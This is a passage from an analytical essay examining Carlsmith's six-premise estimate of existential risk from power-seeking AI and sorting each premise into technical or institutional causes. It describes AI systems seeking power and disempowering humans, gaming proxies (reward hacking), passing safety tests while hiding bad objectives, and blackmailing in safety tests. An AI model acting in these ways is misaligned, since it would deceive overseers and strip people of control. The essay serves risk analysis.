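# Technical and institutional premises in published estimates of AI misalignment risk

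## The six-premise argument and its probabilities

An AI system is misaligned when it competently pursues something its designers did not want. Most such failures would do limited harm, but some researchers worry that capable systems could take power away from humans and keep it, and several have put a probability on that outcome. They usually split the outcome into premises, give each premise a probability and combine the results. Some premises concern how AI systems work, while others concern what companies and governments will do with them. Companies and governments act within an economic system, which here means the ownership, funding and competition under which people develop AI. How much of the estimated risk would remain if people built AI under another economic system, such as state planning in place of competing private firms?

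Readers cannot answer that from an overall figure. A decomposition helps because they can ask whether each premise would still hold. Other writers have most often reused the decomposition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which splits the risk into six premises and arrives at a probability of about 5% by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and offered the numbers as his own views.

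### Misalignment, APS systems and existential catastrophe

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If an AI designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, Carlsmith does not call it misaligned, because it was trying to do what its designer wanted. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to an employee giving a bad presentation. He concedes that he has no rigorous method for telling whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or its competence, and relies on an intuitive distinction.

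The argument concerns misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with an AI's objectives lead it to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. "Power" means whatever helps many kinds of agents reach many kinds of goals, such as money, computing capacity, influence over people, or not being switched off. Carlsmith hypothesizes that a sufficiently capable planner will tend to see that such things are useful, whatever its ultimate goals. He singles out power-seeking because such a system would work against efforts to repair the damage, unlike a melted-down reactor, which is hard to clean up but does not resist.

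Only some AI systems could do this. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy. It need not match humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar low enough to include some systems that would not be very threatening on their own.

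Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, based on a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives. A thermostat does not do this, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective.

A system has strategic awareness if the model of the world it uses to plan represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. A rough test is whether the system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if humans tried to turn it off, and would use that understanding in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is a planner in Carlsmith's sense, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

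The last term is existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, and so could a future in which everyone survived but humans permanently lost any say over what happened. Ord includes in "humanity" new kinds of moral agents that humans might create, so someone could argue that a world run by AI systems could still be a good one. Carlsmith therefore treats the badness of disempowerment as a separate premise.

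### The chain and its arithmetic

The table states the six premises in plain words and gives Carlsmith's 2021 probability for each. He prints only the final product; the running products come from multiplying his figures.

| Premise | Content | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
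| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
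| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Several of these premises are easy to misread. Carlsmith uses "incentives", for example, in a wider sense than usual. He imagines a market for tables in which flammable wood is the only or cheapest material. In his sense, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Likewise, the incentives premise could be true even if nobody wants strategically aware planners as such, provided that the cheapest way of getting useful work out of AI produces them.

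The alignment premise compares the difficulty of building a system that behaves well on the inputs it would actually meet in use with the difficulty of building a flawed one that people would be tempted to deploy. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to meet the stricter standard of behaving well on every physically possible input. He found the premise's comparison much harder to think about, and his 40% is correspondingly tentative.

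Carlsmith likens the trillion dollars of damage (in 2021 prices) to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States sixteen times as much. A world could recover from losses on that scale, so disempowerment needs a separate premise. Both premises concern the combined effects of all misaligned systems. In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith illustrated this by noting that humans as a whole came to dominate chimpanzees without any single human taking over from them.

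Each percentage after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of a premise on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for disempowerment is thus not the chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070. It is the chance that this happens in a world where people can build APS systems, have strong incentives to, find alignment much the harder path, and have already seen misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gives that world a probability of only 13.5%. Written out, with each vertical bar meaning "given", the rule is:

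P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

= 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The rule works even if the premises depend on one another, but whoever estimates the probabilities must imagine that the earlier premises are true and revise their other beliefs accordingly. Carlsmith warns that people may do this badly.

An appendix to his 2021 text shows the conditioning at work. There he compresses the argument into three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much the harder path (35%), and deployed systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. But alignment difficulty has slipped from 40% to 35%, and Carlsmith explains why. The shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and without such incentives a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying.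 So a number that seems to describe an engineering problem shifts when an assumption about incentives drops out. (The matching totals are weak support for the 5%, since by his own account he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.)

Because the argument multiplies the probabilities of its premises, halving any one of them halves the total if the others stay the same. For illustration, if a different economic system halved only the probability of high-impact failures, the total would fall from 5.1% to about 2.6%. But such a system might also change the probability of the disempowerment premise, in either direction. A society careful enough to prevent half of the large failures might be better at containing the rest, which would lower that probability, but it could rise if the failures that got past the society's precautions were the hardest to contain.

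### What the 5% leaves out

Carlsmith considers the product a lower bound, even on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. Developers might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two to account for all these cases.

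The 5% estimate excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong humans and cases in which misalignment leads to catastrophe without power-seeking. This matters for the economic question because a change of economic system might well alter how likely it is that some company or government uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else. The 5% would not reflect that effect, whatever its size.

"Lower bound" describes the logic of the argument and doesn't guarantee that the inputs are cautious. Carlsmith got about 1% when he used low-end values for all the premises and about 40% when he used high-end values. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. Others thought the headline figure was too low. One early commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, the April 2021 announcement, pointed out that 5% amounts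 to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought this was too much confidence, even with the extra point or two. With a range this wide, the 5.1% is more useful as an illustration of how the premises combine than as a forecast.

### Revisions since 2021

Carlsmith soon agreed that the figure was too low. In the March 2022 talk he said he had raised his numbers, "especially for premises two through five" (incentives, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment). His estimate was then somewhere above 10%, and when pressed by a questioner he confirmed that this was his credence in all six premises together. He had not settled on new values for the individual premises. In May 2022 he added a note to the original text giving the overall probability as above 10%, but left the six percentages unchanged.

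Modest increases in four of the six premises are enough to double the total. If timelines and catastrophe stay at 65% and 95%, the total reaches about 10% when each of the other premises rises by a little under a fifth: incentives from 80% to about 94%, alignment difficulty from 40% to 47%, high-impact failures from 65% to 77%, and disempowerment from 40% to 47%. These values are only illustrative, and many other combinations would give the same total. Carlsmith might have become more pessimistic mainly about the technology or mainly about the people in charge of it, and "above 10%" is consistent with either.

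He does not seem to have published a revised set since. In March 2023 Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced a condensed text for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection published by Oxford University Press in 2025. The conclusion he quotes from it repeats the "greater than 10%" estimate but describes the likelihood of the premises in words. He thinks it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents become feasible in his lifetime, expects strong incentives to build them, and finds the later steps "plausible". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes his statement of the six premises from the 2025 version. That statement still uses the 2070 date and gives no probabilities. People therefore still use the 2021 percentages, although *AI probability trees*, which also lists them, notes that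 Carlsmith no longer fully endorses them.

The timelines figure is probably the most out of date. In April 2021, Carlsmith cited, among other evidence, the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose users then gave a 54% chance of human-machine parity in intelligence by 2040. By September 2023, according to *Summary existential risk from power seeking AI*, they gave more than 90%. Parity on Metaculus's terms differs from an APS system, but the change points fairly clearly to a higher timelines figure. If the timelines premise were certain and the other five kept their 2021 values, the product would be 7.9%. In some ways this is the better figure for comparing economic systems, since it estimates the danger once the technology is within reach.

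### Why this chain is the main case

Thorstad, a critic of the argument, calls Carlsmith's version "a leading formulation" of it. The format is still in use, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* breaks a similar case into five core claims. Calculating the risk requires a probability for each premise, but few authors had supplied any. For his 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, which he also posted under the name Froolow, Bates searched the archives of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites that host much of the discussion of AI risk. He looked for models that laid out every step between the present and a catastrophe and gave each step a probability, so that a reader could reproduce the result. That requirement excluded some of the best-known writing on the subject, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which contains no such estimates.

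Eleven models passed, Carlsmith's own and ten from reviewers who had put their own probabilities on his premises. When Bates asked forum readers what he had missed, they pointed him to about twenty estimates of single steps but no other complete model. He also looked for the changes behind Carlsmith's move from 5% to above 10%, but found none published. His search covered two websites and ended in 2022, so it does not cover academic work elsewhere or anything more recent. Still, the ten reviewers, and later a panel of superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), all kept Carlsmith's premises and changed only the probabilities. Sorting the six premises by whether they depend on technology or institutions therefore applies to their estimates as well as his.

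## How to tell a technical premise from an institutional one

A premise is technical if its probability depends on how AI systems work, regardless of who builds them, and institutional if its probability depends on what companies, governments and other organisations choose to do. The two are easy to confuse because organisations build every AI system and are limited by the technology available. One way to separate them is to imagine that different people own, fund and compete to build AI, while the facts about computation and learning stay the same, and ask whether the premise becomes more or less likely. Carlsmith does not classify his six premises this way, and nobody else seems to have done so for all six, so the resulting classifications are not his.

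### The test

1. List the reasons the author gives for the probability.
2. Imagine AI development in the hands of very different organisations, such as a single well-funded public laboratory with no rivals and no deadline. Keep the technology and the earlier premises as they are. A reason that would be just as strong in that world is technical.
3. If the reason would be weaker or stronger, go back to the world as it is and change only the economic system, for example by replacing competing private firms with state planning. Leave governments, armies and office hierarchies in place. If the reason still changes, it is system-specific. If it does not, it is institutional but would arise in any economy.

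Each probability in the chain is conditional on the earlier premises, so those premises have to stay true. For the disempowerment premise, for example, misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage in both the market economy and the planned economy being compared.

"Facts" here means what is true of the technology, whether or not anyone has found it out. One such fact is whether there is a cheap and reliable way to stop a capable planner from seeking power. Whether someone finds one by 2070 also depends on who pays for the research. The thought experiment can therefore change research budgets, but not whether such a method exists.

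An invented example from medicine shows how the steps work. Suppose a new drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, and someone wants to know how likely a clinical trial is to miss this. If 3,000 patients take part, the chance that none of them suffers the damage is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The rarity of the damage is a technical reason, because the drug would do the same thing to the liver if a ministry made it. But the trial might also miss the damage because an overworked official overlooks a case, which could happen in any economy that has officials. Or the manufacturer might leave a case out of the results to protect its sales. That reason is system-specific, since it would weaken if the manufacturer earned nothing from selling the drug. (It might not vanish, because a ministry that had promised the drug by a certain date could also be tempted to hide bad news.)

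Two of these three reasons concern people, although "The trial will miss the damage" sounds like a premise about statistics. The names of Carlsmith's premises can mislead in the same way. His incentives premise sounds institutional, and one of his reasons for it is that planning and strategic awareness are useful for things people want done, such as selling products or winning wars. But he also counts whatever the cheapest techniques happen to produce, and he argues that planning may emerge as a by-product. A system trained only to predict text could come to make plans internally without its designers wanting this or being able to tell. That last reason involves no incentives except whatever led people to train a powerful text predictor. The timelines premise sounds technical, but it requires APS systems to be "financially feasible" as well as possible.

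### Why "institutional" does not mean "capitalist"

Some institutional reasons to worry about AI do not depend on capitalism, and rivalry between states is the clearest example. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put American forces at a disadvantage. Two planned economies preparing for war with each other would face the same pressure. Bureaucratic error can also happen without shareholders, as it did in the Soviet Union at Chernobyl.

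A reason that would arise in any economy can still be open to change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases in which states, some of them hostile to one another, agreed to limit a dangerous technology. They think this is harder than regulating companies at home, because there is no authority above countries to enforce the rules. So the third step of the test is only about whether a new economic system would change such a reason, and it leaves open whether a treaty could.

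System-specific reasons can also lower a probability. A company that expects customers to sue over a dangerous product may be more careful than a ministry nobody can sue. Market competition might therefore raise the probability of one premise and lower that of another, and it might push the probability of a single premise in both directions.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Several published classifications may seem to do this sorting already. The closest is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division into accident, misuse and structural risk. When they wrote, most discussions of AI risk distinguished only accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, from misuse, in which people use it unethically. They argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so suggest remedies aimed at one agent, such as making an engineer more careful or denying a terrorist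 access to the technology. A structural perspective starts from the idea that changing one agent often leaves the risk about the same. They suggest that, with an avalanche, asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

Their main example is a crash in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman crossing the road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit because of its poor market prospects.

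By this test, the crash had causes of every kind. The brake's tendency to stop the car needlessly was a technical problem. The engineers' wish to impress a new boss could also have arisen in a state research institute. The fear of comparison with competitors depended more on the market, although a planned economy with two rival design bureaus might have produced some of it. "Accident" is therefore a poor substitute for "technical". "Structure" is a better substitute for "institutional", but it covers both competition for customers and military rivalry, so it is too broad to answer the economic question.

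*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a follow-up forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, raises a more basic difficulty by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI's existential risk is structural, because all of it can be examined for bad incentives. In a later comment, the post's author added that failures often come from a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and doubted that it helps to label each risk by whichever is "mostly" to blame.

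If this is right, it is also wrong to ask what proportion of Carlsmith's 5% is institutional, if that means dividing the possible catastrophes into separate groups. But the post endorses asking how much a given risk would fall if someone changed the incentives of the people involved. The test is to ask this about each reason, which doesn't require dividing the catastrophes.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, also use the word "structural", but for patterns that language models absorb from their training text. That text includes contracts, ultimatums and unequal treaties as well as examples of kindness. They argue that when a model blackmails someone in a safety test, it is generalising from how people behave when one side has all the leverage. They describe blackmail as a hybrid of two ordinary kinds of human relationship, one based on authority and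 one on market prices.

This reason is mostly technical by the test, although the mention of market prices makes it sound specific to one system. Sornette and colleagues hold that both kinds of relationship exist in every society. Past institutions influenced the text that people have already produced, but a change of ownership tomorrow would not alter it. The reason would become institutional to the extent that a different developer would choose different training data.

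### Classifying by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives an exhaustive classification of large-scale harms caused by AI, based on who built the AI and what the builders expected and intended. Critch and Russell borrow the method from safety engineers, who list the ways a system can fail by asking questions whose possible answers cover every case.

| Type of harm | What puts a harm in this type |
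|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is primarily accountable for the technology |
| Bigger than expected | One group is accountable, but it did not expect a major impact on society |
| Worse than expected | The group expected a major impact, but not a substantial risk |
| Willful indifference | The group anticipated harm and did not intend it, but went ahead for the sake of something like profit or influence |
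| Criminal weaponization | The group intended harm and was not primarily acting for a state |
| State weaponization | The group intended harm and was primarily acting for a state |

This classification works well for deciding whom to regulate or hold responsible, as Critch and Russell intended. They note that a classification can cover every case without being useful. For example, one could sort harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

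For the economic question it has two gaps. It asks whether the builders acted for a state only once it has established that they intended harm. A company and a government laboratory that both release a dangerous system through carelessness therefore end up in the same row. Misaligned power-seeking is by definition something the designers did not intend, so it would normally fall in the first four rows, where the classification does not distinguish public from private builders. The other gap is in the row for willful indifference, which puts profit and influence side by side. Officials seek influence under any economic system, whereas profit matters much more under some than under others. (That row also catches an awkward case for Carlsmith, in which designers think a system may well seek power and deploy it anyway. He counts the power-seeking as unintended, but admits that this is not especially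 principled.)

The first row leaves out the most detail. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates their managers, and those that keep humans fall behind because they cannot match their rivals' prices. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they can close deals faster. Eventually they can mine, build, ship and manufacture without any human input, and they use up resources that people need to live. Auditors cannot make sense of the companies' records, and people fail to agree on when and how to stop the companies.

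The price competition in this story depends almost entirely on the economic system. The software's opacity is largely technical and would also hinder a planning ministry's auditors. Governments could fail to agree on a shutdown under any economic system. Classifying the story under "diffusion of responsibility" does not show these differences.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts risks by the path to catastrophe. On the decisive path, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or its potential. On the accumulative path, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Her example of the accumulative path is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack shuts down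 power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response.

Neither path depends on only one kind of institution. In the 2040 story, corporations resist the taxes that would have funded a basic income for people who lost their jobs, a cause specific to the economic system. But an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one also split the world economy between them, which states might do under many economic systems. On the decisive path, either a company or an army could build the superintelligent system.

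The distinction is more useful for finding what an estimate leaves out. Kasirzadeh cites Carlsmith as an example of the conventional, decisive view. The label fits Carlsmith only loosely, because he adds up the effects of many systems and says he is less focused than some on an extremely rapid escalation. But his chain requires AI systems to seek power, and the 2040 story doesn't. If a slow collapse of that sort were more likely under one economic system than another, Carlsmith's 5% estimate would not reflect the difference. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the same distinction to argue that a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also needs to allow for more ways a catastrophe could happen.

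### When institutions shape the technology

Someone could reject the distinction by arguing that nobody can hold the technology fixed while changing the institutions. Organisations set safety budgets and choose training methods, so they partly decide how hard alignment turns out to be.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) separate the release of a misaligned AI that humans can neither stop nor survive from the social conditions that make such a release more likely. One of those conditions is a race between two teams that each hope to gain wealth or power by finishing first. Even if both teams know that alignment is difficult, they may move resources away from safety to win. Critch and Krueger conclude that a race makes developers more likely to miss misalignment in their own system. The probability of this seemingly technical failure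 therefore depends partly on an institutional premise about competition.

The objection is right about the causes, as the drug trial shows. If the trial had 30,000 patients instead of 3,000, the chance of missing the liver damage would fall from 74% to about 5%, even though the drug would be the same. Nobody can say how much of the 74% comes from the rarity of the damage and how much from the size of the trial, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area comes from its length. But we can calculate how much the chance would change if the trial were larger, and the test requires only that kind of calculation.

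It also helps to separate the reasons within a premise. "Developers will use unsafe methods" combines a claim about how much more expensive or less capable safer methods are with a claim about whether developers will accept that disadvantage, which researchers call the alignment tax. How low the tax could go is a technical matter, while developers' willingness to accept it is institutional. Critch and Russell want replacements or refinements for deep learning that perform about as well and that people can understand, and they cite an argument that this may sacrifice very little performance. Whether that holds for the most capable systems does not depend on who owns them, but a company's decision to switch may depend on whether its rivals do.

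Some reasons can't be separated so neatly into technical and institutional parts, and for those a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. Someone who thinks every health system would settle for a trial of 3,000 patients should estimate that a change of system would remove none of the 74%. Someone who thinks a publicly funded system would pay for 30,000 should estimate that it would remove about 69 percentage points. A range of 0 to 69 points is very wide, but it shows that the disagreement is about how large a trial another system would fund. If a premise about AI produced a range that wide, the test would show what people need to argue about, but not how much of the risk is institutional.

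### Mixed premises and value judgements

A premise is mixed if its author supports it with both technical and institutional reasons and removing either kind would noticeably change the probability. The second condition is needed because almost any forecast about AI depends at least slightly on both kinds. Even the most technical premise assumes that people will keep making computer chips. Carlsmith states his six probabilities in multiples of five percentage points, so a reason that shifts a probability by only a point or two is too small to make one of his premises mixed. A mixed premise may have nothing to do with the economic system, since its institutional reasons might all concern rivalry between states.

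Value judgements need an extra check. If a premise says that some outcome would be terrible, its probability may stay the same whoever builds AI, so the second step would wrongly classify it as technical. Readers can catch this error by also asking whether the probability would change if the technology were different. If it would change in neither case, the premise is neither technical nor institutional.

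Carlsmith's final premise, that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, is the obvious candidate for a value judgement. He is concerned with disempowerment imposed on humans by AI systems they no longer control, and does not assume that humans ought to keep power in every case. Two people could agree about everything that happened up to the disempowerment and still disagree about how much of value humanity had lost. But the premise may not be a pure value judgement, because the loss could also depend on what the AI systems did with their power.

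## The premises about building and aligning AI

Carlsmith's first three premises, on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, describe the situation before anyone deploys a dangerous system. By the test, most of his reasons for them are technical, even for the incentives premise. The institutional reasons are easy to miss because two appear in short phrases, "financially feasible" and "superficially attractive to deploy", and Carlsmith assumes another without arguing for it.

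### Timelines: possible and affordable

Carlsmith did not spend much time on his 65%. Besides the Metaculus forecasts, he cited a model by Ajeya Cotra that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. The model's probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 was above 65%. He also cited a 2017 survey of experts, whose answers varied greatly with the wording of the question. The median expert gave a probability of over 30% or over 50% that machines would beat human workers at every task by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that labour would be fully automated by then. Carlsmith put little weight on those numbers. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but anything under about 10% struck him as "weirdly confident".

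Whether computers can do what an APS system does, and how much computation that takes, are technical questions. Whether anyone will pay for the computation is an institutional question. Forecasts tend to combine the two. Researchers know that larger models perform better only because somebody paid to build them, so a forecast that extends the trend also assumes that somebody will keep paying. A public laboratory with no rivals and no deadline would need just as much computation, but it might buy it more slowly. In 2021, slower spending could have considerably changed the probability of APS systems by 2070, because someone who expected them in about 2060 had to allow for it delaying them past 2070. The premise was therefore partly technical and partly institutional.

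METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this already looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The best model at the time of the forecast had a horizon of about five hours, and a model released two and a half months after that one had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had too few long tasks to measure the newer model precisely, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with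 checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year.

A time horizon does not show whether something is an APS system. The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, and participants in a workshop on it thought that forecasts of other milestones could not be applied directly to APS systems. There are also doubts about the measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be out by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tenfold increases in the horizon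 are not all equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which if anything makes the recent progress more impressive.

The more serious doubts concern work that no one can check automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Business and military strategy probably resemble this messier work more than they resemble METR's software tasks. But a system can count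 as advanced in Carlsmith's sense without being good at strategy, because his list also includes hacking and engineering, which are much easier to check.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues still changed their forecasts because of the estimate. They all now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would prefer automated researchers to a team of the best human ones working without AI. Less than three months earlier,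 the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their forecast makes the institutional assumption that nobody deliberately slows development down by much, although they want companies to pause or slow down.

Even if these dates are far too early, there are still decades before 2070 for APS systems to become feasible. If they were five years away at the present pace, they would be twenty years away at a quarter of that pace, and would still arrive in 2046. Money is also less of an obstacle now that the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment. A change of economic system would therefore affect when APS systems become feasible much more than whether they do so by 2070. The premise is now almost purely technical. A lasting worldwide ban could still make it false, but states would have to agree on one,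 and they might succeed or fail under many economic systems.

### Incentives: a fact about wood

Carlsmith's premise about APS systems has the same structure as his example of the flammable tables, in which the incentive comes from a fact about wood. He assumes that people will have strong incentives to automate research, strategy and other powerful kinds of work. His 80% estimate applies only to whether strategically aware planners will be the useful, cheap or unavoidable way to do it.

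The assumption that the people in charge of AI want to automate such work is more institutional than anything Carlsmith argues for. If they did not want to, there would be little incentive to build APS systems, however useful planning might be. The people running a planned economy might want to automate the work just as much, but Carlsmith's reasons don't show whether they would.

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting strong incentives to build APS systems is that they would be useful, since much valuable work requires choosing actions by their likely results. Strategic awareness, which is close to a basic grasp of what is going on, also helps. He writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems were not uniquely useful.

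His argument about available techniques is partly about data. Many valuable tasks come with too few examples for a system to learn them directly, so the most efficient solution may be to train a general learner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each task. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation. Planning might emerge inside a text predictor, or it might appear when several simple systems interact in ways their designers did not foresee. All of this would apply to government engineers as much as to those at companies.

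One of Carlsmith's arguments does involve competition. He imagines automating a chief executive's planning with several simpler systems. One predicts earnings, one proposes plans, one predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and one divides it into tasks. Together they can plan even if none of them can plan alone. Humans could do some of the steps and so keep a check on the rest, but Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them because they slow the system down. How much they slow it down is a technical matter, but how much the delay hurts a developer depends on whether a rival is moving faster. Without rivals, humans might keep doing those steps, which would make the combined system safer. People would still have an incentive to build it, though, so I would not lower the 80% by much.

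Carlsmith's reasons for doubt are mostly technical as well. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. He also thinks people have often been wrong when they predicted that AI would need the abilities humans use for a task. His institutional reasons are that developers might avoid building planners because they are dangerous or because such systems might deserve moral concern. He doubts that every developer would be so scrupulous.

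Another of his doubts is out of date. In 2021 he observed that existing systems were not strategically aware planners, and took this as a possible clue about which systems would matter economically. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents that plan, use tools and act with little human direction as ubiquitous in modern work. This suggests that 80% is now too low, though it doesn't prove that these agents are strategically aware. Given the assumption that people want powerful work automated, the premise is technical.

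### Five difficulties with alignment

Carlsmith divides preventing misaligned power-seeking into two tasks. Developers have to give a system objectives that do not lead it to seek power on some set of inputs, and they have to stop it from receiving inputs outside that set. He expects five difficulties. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the test to each difficulty. Carlsmith does not apply the test himself.

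| Difficulty | Why it arises | Carlsmith's illustration | What a different developer could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect proxies | Developers reward something that usually goes along with what they want, and a capable system finds ways to get one without the other | An AI rewarded for hitting green blocks during a boat race drove in circles, hitting the same ones | Spending on better human feedback |
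| Selecting behaviour without controlling objectives | Training keeps whatever performs well, and several objectives can produce the same performance | If a green arrow marks every exit in training, a maze-solving system may learn to look for arrows | The range of training situations |
| Poor understanding | People can train a system without knowing how it works | Engineers design bridges part by part from physical principles, which nobody does with a neural network | The share of research that goes into understanding |
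| Adversarial behaviour | A system with bad objectives may serve them best by passing safety tests | Simulated organisms learned to "play dead" when a researcher measured how fast they replicated | The number and variety of tests |
| Stakes of error | Systems that gain power become harder to stop, which leaves less room for trial and error | An engineered virus spreads after it escapes, whereas a crashed plane does no further damage | How much evidence of safety it demands before taking a risk |

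The entries in the last column are real but limited, as the simulated organisms show. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, wanted to delete any mutant that replicated faster than its parent, so he tested each one separately. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause replication during it. He then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to perform certain tasks only some of the time, so some still passed. A larger budget would have paid for more rounds of testing, but the organisms would have kept adapting in each one.

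Better proxies run into a similar problem. People value advanced AI because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, and for the same reason they can't foresee all the ways it might satisfy a proxy without doing what they want. Even if the proxy were perfect, an AI trained on it might learn to pursue something else. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things such as sex and status, and many use contraception.

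Carlsmith cites nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons facilities and laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens as evidence that people handle extreme stakes badly. States run many of these, so the profit motive cannot explain all the failures.

He relies more on institutional reasons to explain why the obvious precautions might not last. Developers could build narrow systems, or give systems only short-term objectives so that they gain little from schemes that take years. But he expects people to want AI that can run factories and pursue political outcomes over long periods, and he expects strong incentives to make the most advanced systems even more capable. He also observes that developers can train and sell larger models without understanding them, and that much of the field does so. A laboratory with no rivals could hold back. Some of the pressure is therefore specific to a competitive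 system, although any government with long-term aims would also want systems that can pursue them.

### From misalignment to power-seeking

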